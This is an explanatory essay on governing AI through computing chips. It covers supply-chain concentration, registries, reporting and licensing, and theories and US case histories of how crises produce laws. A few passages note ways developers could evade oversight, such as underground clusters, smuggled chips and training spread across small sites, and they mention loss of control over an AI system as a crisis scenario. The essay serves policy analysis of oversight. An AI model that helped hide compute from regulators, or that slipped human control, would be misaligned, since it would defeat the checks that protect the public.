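# Compute governance after a crisis: which measures become politically feasible and how quickly they can be enacted

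## What is compute governance?

Compute governance means steering the development and use of artificial intelligence through "compute", the computing power it depends on and the chips that supply it. Some measures already exist. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, the European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute, and many governments subsidise domestic data centres. Stricter measures, such as a register of every advanced chip or a licence for the largest training runs, are still mostly proposals. Whether a crisis could turn them into working law, and how fast, depends partly on what the chips do and who controls them.

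### From chips to models

The model behind a modern chatbot is a large file of numbers called weights, which are set by training. During training, software has the model guess the next word in a text, compares the guess with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make later guesses better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, or single operations, and the best-known legal thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros). An ordinary computer would take far too long to do that much work, so developers connect thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres with heavy power and cooling. Running the trained model is called inference, which takes few chips for a single copy of the model but a great many for a service with a billion users.

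Epoch AI, a research group that studies how much compute exists and who has it, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The later figure is enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's capacity went to research and training and half to inference.

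### Why governments look to the chips

The standard version of the argument for governing AI through chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., February 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. It identifies three technical ingredients of AI: data, algorithms and compute. It credits Tim Hwang, who wrote on the subject in 2018, as one of the first to see compute's importance. The compute used for notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, because developers found that more of it reliably produced better models. Unlike data and algorithms, compute is physical, and the paper lists four properties that make it governable: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

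Large clusters are hard to hide. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues described clusters of tens of thousands of chips that drew dozens of megawatts, in buildings the size of several football fields. Such sites need permits and a grid connection, and most are visible in satellite images. However, a determined owner could put one underground or inside another industrial plant, and no one can tell from a photograph what a data centre is running.

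Excludability means that the holder of a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it or declining to rent it out. Two people also can't use the same computing capacity at once. Ideas don't have these limits. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Chips are also easy to count and compare for anyone with access to them, but outsiders have to rely on estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which draws on company accounts and analysts' estimates, gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of about two. That is precise enough for following the industry, but not for an official trying to determine whether 20,000 particular chips are missing, which is one reason to want a legal duty to report.

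The fourth property is that very few firms can make these chips. The table covers the supply chain from the machines that print a chip's circuits to the companies that train models on it. The information on chipmaking steps comes from Epoch AI, and the information on printing machines comes from Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* A frontier model, in the last row, is one of the most capable models of its time.

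| Step | Main firms |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (with Broadcom), Amazon (with Marvell and Alchip) |
| Manufacture of the processor | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC |
| Ownership of the chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |
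| Frontier model development | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI |

A regulator who wanted to count AI chips and little else would do better to monitor advanced packaging than processor production. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers in the table used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output, because the same production lines also make processors for phones and other devices.

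Epoch AI calculates that the five cloud and internet companies in the table owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Duties on chip owners and duties on model developers therefore fall largely on different companies, and a law that covers only one group will leave out companies in the other.

China is building a parallel chip supply chain, with Huawei as designer and SMIC as manufacturer. Its weak point is the EUV machine. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) take the late 2030s as their starting point for Chinese machines at commercial scale. Beijing aims to produce chips with EUV in 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The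 prototype has yet to make a working chip. These dates differ partly because the earlier ones are for a first chip and the later one is for commercial production. But the slower forecast deserves some caution, because it also put commercial Chinese immersion deep ultraviolet machines, an older type, in the mid-2030s, and Kwang and Lee relay reports that mass production of those has already begun.

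### What has changed since 2024

Later work keeps the core of the argument but applies it more narrowly. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that the supply chain is still extremely concentrated, but adds that tracking new chips looks considerably easier than finding those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) holds that nobody today could build a covert factory for frontier chips, because such a plant would have to be so large and complex. The chips already in circulation are the harder problem, especially smuggled ones, which leave no formal records.

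How much old chips matter depends on how quickly total compute grows. Epoch AI notes that, at recent rates, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all compute. If growth continued, a registry of only new chips would cover most of the world's stock within about two years, which is encouraging for a government starting late. Barnett would reply that shares are the wrong measure, because a small untracked share of a very large stock may still be enough for a dangerous training run.

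Algorithmic progress is the bigger worry. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold drop takes between about seven months and a little over two years. A rule that takes three years to draft and set up could end up applying to quite different technology from what it was written for. Developers may also learn to train across many small sites, none large enough to attract attention.

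In 2024 the field focused on training, which was thought to mostly determine a model's abilities. Developers now get a good deal of extra ability from inference, by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveys the main compute thresholds (the EU's, the lapsed American one, and the UK's voluntary benchmarks) and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen and add controls on deployed models. Barnett is less worried as long as dangerous amounts of inference need big clusters, which a monitoring regime would cover anyway, but much more worried once a dangerous model exists. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, whereas a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. Compute governance is strongest before a model exists, so a slow response to a crisis does more harm here than in most areas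 of regulation.

### Tracking, reporting and licensing

Chip tracking is any system that records or checks where AI chips are, through a registry, inspections or signals from the chips. For example, a reseller ships 500 chips to a data centre abroad, both firms enter the serial numbers in a ledger, and an inspector can later count the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* describes the fullest version, which follows each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility.

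A reporting requirement is a duty to tell a government about chips, data centres, training runs or incidents, but not to seek its permission. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, is the standard example. It required companies to notify the US government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump has since revoked it.

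Licensing forbids an activity until a government approves it. Under the proposals for AI, a developer planning a very large training run would submit an application describing its safety measures and wait for an answer. Export controls, which govern what goods may go abroad, to whom and for what use, often work this way already. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls on chips, can require a seller to obtain a licence before shipping.

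Reporting demands the least of companies and the state. A company knows roughly what it is training and where, and the state needs an office that can read the forms and keep them secure. Sastry and colleagues warn that these files would be a prime target for spies. Tracking demands more, because it applies to every firm that handles a chip, including resellers, and someone has to check the records against the actual machines. Licensing demands the most, because the company must wait for approval, and officials must judge whether a training run is safe enough and take the blame if they are wrong. Critics add that licensing could keep out smaller competitors and let the largest firms capture their regulator.

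This ranking is approximate. A paper registry is little more than a reporting duty, and location verification, a technical check that a chip is in or near its declared place, may take more engineering than a simple licensing scheme.

### What counts as a crisis

A crisis here is a sudden, widely visible event that leads officials to treat AI, or the chips it depends on, as an urgent problem. This excludes slow harms such as gradual job losses, however large they become. Three kinds of event fit this definition, and they suggest different remedies.

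AI systems can do damage by accident or through misuse. An agent might shut down a hospital's network by mistake, or a criminal group might use a model to write its attack code. There are victims, and usually a developer or user to hold responsible, so people naturally demand incident reports or prior approval. Compute rules won't always fit these cases, because a small, specialised model can be dangerous even if it was never trained or run on a large cluster.

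A sudden jump in capability may hurt nobody but show officials that a system or a rival can do something they had thought was years away. People can draw opposite political lessons from it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model in early 2025, after training it with surprisingly little compute, some observers concluded that chip controls were hopeless. Others, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, answered that developers still need large numbers of chips to run experiments and serve users.

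In a chip security scandal, prosecutors might uncover a smuggling ring, or journalists might find a large cluster in a country that was not supposed to have one. The problem is the hardware, whatever the models are doing, so tracking chips is the obvious remedy. Lawmakers can support it without taking a view on how dangerous AI is.

A real event can fit more than one of these types. For example, a chip theft that leads to a cyberattack is both a scandal and a case of misuse, and the description that prevails may determine which tool policymakers consider.

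### Four dates and two lags

Politicians and journalists often treat four different dates as one. A measure is announced when a government says it intends to act, which binds nobody. It is adopted when a legislature or agency completes the binding text, in force once companies must obey it, and working once it does what it was meant to do. Some routes bring two of these dates close together. For example, a US interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it.

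"Working" is the hardest of the four to define. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues for the means to pause AI development worldwide, separates setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, and compares verification to a tax audit. By that standard, a registry works when inspectors can pick a chip listed in it, locate it, and notice if it is missing. A reporting rule works when officials read the reports and can tell when one is missing. A licensing regime works when officials can decide applications on their merits and detect developers who never applied. The law may be ready before the technology is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main policies that rely on hardware or compute controls assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

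The enactment lag is the time from a shock to the adoption of a binding rule. The implementation lag is the time from adoption to the rule's working in practice. An invented case shows how they differ:

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | A trial reveals that smugglers moved 30,000 AI chips | Shock |
| 15 March 2027 | A minister promises a national chip registry | Announced |
| 1 September 2027 | Parliament passes the registry act | Adopted |
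| 1 January 2028 | Firms must start recording transfers | In force |
| 1 March 2029 | Inspectors can trace any registered chip and detect a missing one | Working |

The enactment lag is six months and the implementation lag is eighteen months, though journalists would have reported that the government acted in two weeks. For the fourteen months after January 2028, honest firms bear the cost of the registry while careful smugglers face little more risk than before.

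Shortening one lag can lengthen the other. If parliament had passed the act in April without specifying how to mark the chips or who would inspect them, the enactment lag would have shrunk to about a month, but officials would still have had to decide both before the registry could work.

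## Why do some crises produce new rules and others none?

In the hypothetical case of the 30,000 smuggled chips, parliament passed a registry act six months after the trial. Real legislatures often do nothing after a crisis, or adopt measures only loosely related to it. Since the 1970s, political scientists have offered several explanations, based mostly on American experience with disasters, pollution and social policy. They broadly agree that public attention is scarce and brief, but differ on what determines how legislatures respond while it lasts.

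### The policy window

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He divided politics into three largely independent "streams". As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes them, the problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to see as the government's business. The policy stream holds the proposals that experts and officials draft and refine, and the strongest of these are well thought out, technically workable and easy to carry out. The politics stream covers elections, political events and the general climate.

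When the three come together, supporters have a limited time, called a policy window, to pass a measure that had been blocked. Some windows open on schedule, such as after an election, and others without warning. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most close unused because attention shifts to another problem before anyone has dealt with the first. For the same reason, they think solutions may have to exist before policymakers start looking for them.

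A crisis therefore presents a problem and perhaps creates the political will to address it, but the bill comes from "policy entrepreneurs", people in or around government who promote a proposal and wait for a chance to pass it. Their proposal needn't have much to do with the crisis. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues) cites research on how George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the aftermath of the September 11 attacks to argue for invading Iraq. Reformers also used the closer coordination between health agencies during COVID-19 to change treatment for drug addiction.

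For compute, this gives an advantage to whoever has a finished text. After a smuggling trial, a legislator with a complete registry bill is better placed than a colleague who prefers licensing but hasn't drafted a bill.

Kingdon's theory has two limits. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it, the theory mainly explains how an issue reaches the agenda. Many issues get that far without becoming law. The theory is also hard to disprove, because any outcome can be explained afterwards by saying that the window was open or that a stream was missing. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that its concepts are flexible enough to fit most cases and that most scholars apply them superficially. The claim about drafting is easier to test, because anyone can compare the date of a draft with the date of a shock.

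### Sudden events and fading attention

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and that affects a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at almost the same time, so officials and companies have little chance to agree on an account of it first. A leap in AI capability that hurts nobody can qualify, but only if it suggests future harm.

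Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of these events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Some also mobilised interest groups, which then tried to widen or contain the issue. Reformers could argue that the event would not have happened, or would have done less damage, "if only" the government had acted. After a smuggling trial, "if only someone had recorded the serial numbers" is a direct argument for a registry. It is a weak argument after an accident such as a hospital shutdown, which serial numbers would not have prevented.

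Birkland's definition identifies only potential focusing events. Petridou and colleagues, including Birkland, concede that nobody can know beforehand whether a particular event will change the agenda. They add that calling something a crisis is itself a political act. The theory explains how people fight over an event better than it predicts which events will change the agenda.

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs considered how long reformers have to act. He described a five-stage cycle of public attention. First, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. Some event then alarms people and makes them very confident that society can fix the problem. In the third stage, they gradually realise what a fix would cost. Interest then declines, and the problem enters a long final stage in which it only occasionally regains attention.

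In the third stage, people discover that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit many of them, as smog comes from cars. Interest then falls as some people lose heart, some avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. Downs expected this cycle for problems with three features: they hurt only a minority, they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. AI accidents have had the first two features so far. The third is more doubtful, since AI may stay interesting for longer than smog did.

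If Downs is right, reformers do best with measures that appear to place little burden on the public. Requiring a dozen companies to report their training runs places almost none. A strict cap on compute could make popular services slower or more expensive, and voters would notice. Timing also matters. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tests Downs's idea on American government, finds that organisational activity peaks when public concern is highest or immediately afterwards.

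Downs wrote that new agencies and programmes "almost always persist" afterwards, and gave as an example the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the US war on poverty. Congress replaced that office within three years of his article. But Head Start, a preschool programme that began there, still exists, so a programme can outlive the agency that started it.

### Long stability, then a jump

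In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones start from the long periods in which policy hardly changes, and compare normal politics to a thermostat. When one group pushes policy too far in its direction, its opponents mobilise and push back. This negative feedback absorbs most shocks. Specialists handle the issue, few outsiders take an interest, and each year's policy resembles the last.

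Occasionally the feedback turns positive, so that when leaders talk about a problem, the public worries more, and leaders then talk about it even more. Change in one place then makes change elsewhere more likely. For example, Mississippi's attorney general promoted a new legal theory against the tobacco industry, and other states copied it, which led to a national settlement that cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars. These sudden changes often involve a new venue, such as a court or a state government, where the usual specialists have less control.

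*Essays on Policy Dynamics* attributes the pattern to political institutions and the limited attention of the people in them. Politicians can't follow everything, so they leave most subjects to specialists until something forces them to deal with one. American policy on chip exports fits this description reasonably well, since BIS and a few congressional committees do most of the routine work. Baumgartner and Jones would expect years of small amendments, followed by a large change in a short time if presidents, courts or state legislatures took up the issue. Their theory concerns the size of the change, while Kingdon's is mostly about which proposal gets through. Neither theory predicts whether a particular shock will produce a large change or little change.

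### Chatham House's four factors

The most direct attempt to apply this thinking to AI is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Chatham House, the London international affairs institute. The paper names four factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance.

- **Framing.** People may see an incident as an isolated failure or as a sign of a wider threat. British ministers presented COVID-19 as a security threat, which freed resources they could not otherwise have used.
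- **Legitimate authority.** Someone has to be able to get past the usual vetoes, and others have to accept that person's or body's right to do so.
- **Existing institutional channels.** Legal mandates, international forums and emergency procedures turn decisions into action. Crises speed up their use but rarely create them.
- **Aligned incentives.** Enough of the important players must gain from keeping the reform once the emergency is over.

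The evidence comes from desk research and expert interviews on three crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hurt every large economy. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, and extensive banking reforms followed. WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain's recently created National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the response, and the country later centralised its handling of cyber crises. COVID-19 did far more harm than either, yet it produced few lasting international mechanisms, partly because governments disputed its origins and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers.

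Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, especially when the factors tend to occur together. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the cases for their different styles of response, and did not include a matched set of crises after which governments did nothing. They also judged both the conditions and the results in hindsight, and their standard for success is inconsistent. They count WannaCry as a success because it led to reforms inside Britain, despite minimal international results, but count COVID-19 as a failure because of its international results, even though governments imposed sweeping measures at home. For someone who wants to know whether one country could set up a chip registry, COVID-19 is much less discouraging than the paper makes it look.

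The best-supported of the four is probably existing channels, since it also follows from Kingdon's reasoning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds a little evidence from AI. It lists 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI emergency and rates 13 of them against a range of scenarios. In those ratings, existing institutions could partly cope with biological and cyber emergencies, but much less with the loss of control over an AI system. The study was a pilot that rated no capability more than twice, and it looked at emergency response rather than lawmaking.

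A crisis does little by itself to determine which rules follow. In *Policy Shock* (2017), Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear and colleagues compare government responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several countries. The responses varied a great deal, even to the same event. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, for example, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors, while France kept nuclear power as its main source of electricity. The two countries had different parties, publics and energy industries. The book favours standing bodies that can investigate a crisis properly, and rules that governments plan from the outset to revise.

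### Are laws made in a crisis bad laws?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks the rules adopted after a crisis are often poorly chosen. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she examined the law that Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It required fully independent audit committees, restricted the consulting services that auditors could sell to their clients, and banned most company loans to executives. Reformers had been promoting such ideas for years, and Congress adopted them in a hurry. Romano reviewed the available research and found little support for the view that these measures would improve companies' conduct or performance. She is criticizing the same process that Kingdon describes, in which a crisis creates an opening for existing proposals.

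John Coffee of Columbia Law School argued in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that only a crisis makes the public angry enough to overcome financial firms' opposition to reform. Investors are numerous and scattered, and each has little at stake, while financial firms are few, rich and well organised, so the firms win in quiet times. Insisting on calm deliberation therefore means, in practice, choosing no reform. He was more worried about what happens after new rules pass. Once public attention fades, firms lobby the agencies that write the detailed rules, regulators' budgets tighten and enforcement weakens, until the next crash starts the cycle again.

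They disagree about whether a careful law could pass without a crisis. The EU's AI Act suggests that one sometimes can, since it was finalised in 2024 after years of negotiation and without an AI disaster. But Wilkinson and colleagues note that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken its requirements for the most general models, which is roughly what Coffee would expect.

Romano's remedy is the sunset clause, under which a law expires after a set number of years unless the legislature renews it. Legislators could then act quickly and correct their mistakes once they had evidence. Coffee objects that the law would expire when the public had lost interest but the industry was still watching. Experience with the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, doesn't fully support either of them. In 2006, Congress made 14 of the Act's 16 expiring surveillance powers permanent,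 so the sunset clause led to few cuts and no wholesale repeal. Security agencies strongly defended those powers, whereas companies that needed a licence for large training runs would strongly oppose the requirement, so Coffee's objection carries more weight for licensing. Yet the case for some review is also unusually strong, because better algorithms can make a compute threshold obsolete within a few years. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would partly address both concerns.

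Romano worries about ideas that are ready but untested, while Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) worry about a government with nothing ready. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, they expect such a government either to overreact, because a crackdown is its only option, or to find that it has no means of acting. Their example is Mythos, a powerful cybersecurity model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In early June the White House set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government. Less than two weeks later the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide, and by the end of the month it had lifted the ban.

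One erratic episode under one administration is weak evidence for a general rule. But it makes the strict version of Romano's position harder to defend, because officials who lack a tested proposal may impose a ban instead of waiting for better research. It also gives reformers a reason to test a registry or a reporting form on a small scale before a crisis, when mistakes do less harm.

### Predictions to test

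Together these theories imply several things about what should happen after an AI crisis. Some of them conflict.

1. **Measures drafted before the shock pass first.** This is Kingdon's prediction. It fails if a bill written from scratch afterwards overtakes a finished one on the same subject.
2. **Existing agencies get new powers before governments create new agencies.** In the United States this favours chip tracking, which BIS could run, over licensing of AI models, which has no obvious home.
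3. **The remedy fits the event.** If Birkland's "if only" argument decides the matter, chip scandals lead to tracking and accidents with models lead to incident reporting or prior approval. Kingdon would be less surprised by a mismatch, because entrepreneurs attach their proposals to whatever problem comes along.
4. **Adoption clusters around the peak of attention.** A steady trickle of important laws over the following years would count against Downs.
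5. **Cheap measures beat costly ones.** Downs would look at the cost to the public, and Coffee at the cost to organised companies. A licensing rule that burdens only five firms is therefore a good test, especially once the headlines have stopped.
6. **Policy changes very little or a great deal.** Baumgartner and Jones would expect few reforms of middling size.
7. **The law survives but its enforcement weakens.** Early repeal would count against Downs, while a regulator whose budget and staff kept growing after the public lost interest would count against Coffee.

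## How quickly were laws passed after past disasters?

Several of these predictions concern speed, and past American laws allow a rough check. The table gives the enactment lag for nine federal laws, meaning the time from the shock to the president's signature. Sarbanes-Oxley appears twice because two scandals led to it.

| Shock | Count starts | Law | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom accounting fraud | 25 June 2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (company accounts and audits) | 30 July 2002 | 35 |
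| September 11 attacks | 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act (surveillance and policing) | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
| September 11 attacks | 11 September 2001 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act (airport security) | 19 November 2001 | 69 |
| Thalidomide birth defects | 15 July 1962 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments (proof that drugs work) | 10 October 1962 | 87 |
| Enron bankruptcy | 2 December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 30 July 2002 | 240 |
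| Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings | 11 October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (proof that drugs are safe) | 25 June 1938 | 257 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill | 24 March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 18 August 1990 | 512 |
| Second Boeing 737 MAX crash | 10 March 2019 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act | 27 December 2020 | 658 |
| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy | 15 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act (banks and financial markets) | 21 July 2010 | 674 |
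| Bhopal gas leak | 2 December 1984 | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | 17 October 1986 | 684 |

Congress's records give the signing dates of the *USA PATRIOT Act* (2001), the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) and the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), and federal agencies' histories give most of the older dates. The lags between disaster and law range from 35 to 684 days. These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, and they are famous partly because a law followed.

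### Where to start counting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law eight months after Enron collapsed and five weeks after the WorldCom scandal broke. Enron, an energy trading company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress held hearings and members wrote bills, but by the spring the effort seemed to have lost momentum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability*. In late June the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and Congress returned to the subject.

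The SEC Historical Society argues that Enron alone would have led to a modest law based on Representative Michael Oxley's bill. A week before WorldCom's announcement, the Senate banking committee had approved a stricter bill by Senator Paul Sarbanes. Share prices were falling and elections were approaching. The Dow Jones index fell 390 points on the day that negotiators from the two chambers first met. The House passed the final bill 423 to 3, and the Senate passed it 99 to 0 (Financial History, 2022).

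The 35 days therefore cover only the end of a process that began with Enron. For a government with no bill, 240 days is the better guide, though 35 days is possible if a bill has already passed a committee.

The start date is ambiguous in other cases too. The thalidomide lag is 87 days if counted from a front-page story in the *Washington Post*, but about ten and a half months if counted from November 1961, when the drug's German maker withdrew it. Counting from the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, raises that lag from 658 to 790 days. People can therefore make Congress look quicker or slower by choosing a later or earlier starting event.

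### Shocks that led to no comparable law

In September 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed that hackers had taken personal data on about 147 million Americans. The following May, Congress made credit freezes free. Seven years after the breach, Congress had still not passed a general law on how companies must protect such data or report its theft.

The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed eleven workers and caused a much larger spill than the Exxon Valdez. The House passed a drilling-safety bill that July by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. Mulkern, reporting for Greenwire during the debate, found that people who had worked on the 1990 oil law thought the political conditions could be even harder this time. In 2012 Congress did pass a law that directed most of the civil fines to restoring the Gulf coast. As with Equifax, this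 was a fairly uncontroversial measure on a related subject, and it did not address the main question of drilling safety.

The third case is the 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, which has a section of its own below.

Leaving out disasters that led to no comparable law makes Congress look faster than it is. The nine laws in the table came from eight events, if Enron and WorldCom count as one. Taking the fastest law for each event, the median lag is about 385 days. The three events without a comparable law have all gone longer than 684 days, the slowest lag in the table, and including them raises the median to 658 days. If there were nine such events instead of three, most events would have led to no law and there would be no median. Nobody has a full list of American disasters, so the true proportion that led to a law is unknown.

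Legal writers often make the mistake of generalizing only from disasters that led to legislation. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a journal article on that law, treats crisis followed by legislation as a regular pattern, but cites only cases in which Congress acted. Its examples are Bhopal, the Exxon Valdez and Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State that led to the Superfund clean-up law.

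Disasters that led to new laws usually followed earlier ones that had not. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how a Tennessee company killed more than 100 people by dissolving a useful drug, sulfanilamide, in a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Food and Drug Administration head Walter Campbell pointed out at the time that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had already killed and blinded people. Others had died of liver damage from cinchophen, which doctors often recommended. Those earlier deaths had not led to a new law, so a researcher who started from them would have recorded a failure.

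### A fast case: thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug prices in 1959. At his hearings, a former drug company executive said that some heavily advertised products didn't work. By 1961 Kefauver had a bill that would, among other things, give the FDA more control over drug trials. Drug companies, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some of Kefauver's fellow Democrats opposed it, according to FDA historian John Swann in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The Kennedy White House didn't support it at first.

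Thalidomide was a sedative that companies sold in more than 40 countries, partly for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in some 8,000 to 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was thin, despite heavy pressure from the company seeking approval.

At first, little of this reached the American public. In the spring of 1962 the heart specialist Helen Taussig described the birth defects to Congress, but the press carried only a couple of reports. Kefauver's staff then leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page in July. In August President Kennedy warned Americans that the drug might still be in their medicine cabinets, because the company had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, according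 to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

The facts about thalidomide had been available for months, but it took Kefauver, a senator with a drug bill to pass, to turn them into a public shock. He had to give up the price controls in his original bill, as *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* notes, and the FDA added provisions aimed at preventing another thalidomide disaster.

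The law only partly addressed the disaster that prompted it. Its most important new requirement was proof that a drug works, but thalidomide worked well as a sedative, and the old law had kept it off the American market. The tighter control of trials did address what had gone wrong. Kingdon's account of ready-made proposals fits the proof requirement, and Birkland's "if only" argument fits the trial controls.

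Thalidomide had been on sale in Britain, and officials there were already discussing reform in private, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, a history of British drug regulation. Yet the Medicines Act wasn't passed until 1968 and took effect only in 1971. Britain suffered more harm than the United States but took years longer to legislate, so the amount of harm can't have determined the pace.

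### A slow case: the Exxon Valdez

Oil spill legislation was even further along than Kefauver's bill. Representative Walter Jones introduced a version on 16 March 1989. Eight days later, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. A House committee had held its first hearings on such a bill fourteen years earlier, and the full House had passed one in five Congresses.

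Before the spill, a dispute over state law had held up federal legislation. Some states made polluters pay without any limit, and the House bill would have replaced the differing state laws with a single federal standard. Members who wanted strict liability refused to give up the state laws. The spill strengthened their position, and in November 1989 the House voted to let states keep their own rules. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* describes the winners as almost surprised by how much they had won.

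By then both chambers had passed a bill, but they needed nine more months to reconcile the two versions, according to *1990* by Alyeska Pipeline, which runs the pipeline that brings the oil to the port. The House version revived the argument over state law because it would have put into effect international treaties that protected some tankers from unlimited state liability. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported in June that George Mitchell, the Senate Democratic leader, led the fight against this. The final law left state liability rules in place.

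Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous final votes partly to three other offshore spills that happened within 24 hours of each other.

Finished drafts were not enough in this case. Congress had many, but its members had never agreed on who should set the rules, and the spill forced them to resume that argument. A federal compute bill that overrode state AI laws could face the same dispute, even if its technical parts were well written.

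### A failed case, so far: East Palestine

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. It spilled vinyl chloride, which can cause cancer, and the authorities decided to burn off some of the chemicals. Ohio's senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican JD Vance, introduced the *Railway Safety Act of 2023* (2023) 26 days later. Their bill called for more trackside sensors to detect overheating wheels, at least two crew members on every freight train, tougher inspections and higher fines. The senators could draw on about 190 rail safety recommendations that federal accident investigators had already made and nobody had satisfactorily carried out.

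A Senate committee approved the rail safety bill introduced after the East Palestine derailment by 16 votes to 11, according to Sen. Maria Cantwell's office, but neither chamber voted on it. Romm reports in *A year after East Palestine derailment, rail industry blocks new safety rules* that the five largest railroads spent about $17 million on lobbying in the year after the accident. The railroads had some fair points, including that a rule requiring two people aboard would have made no difference because the train had three. The House Republicans Sam Graves and Troy Nehls, who chaired the relevant committee and subcommittee, refused to hold hearings on the bill. Graves's office said that Congress should wait for the investigators' final report.

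By the first anniversary, seven Senate Republicans were likely to support the bill, according to The Intercept's *One Year After East Palestine* (2024). With all 51 Democrats, that made 58 votes, two short of the number needed to overcome a filibuster. Josh Hawley, a Republican co-sponsor, said opponents meant to wait until "the public pressure eases off a little bit" and then let the bill die. Opponents only had to prevent a vote, so they could wait for public attention to fade, as Downs's attention cycle predicts it will.

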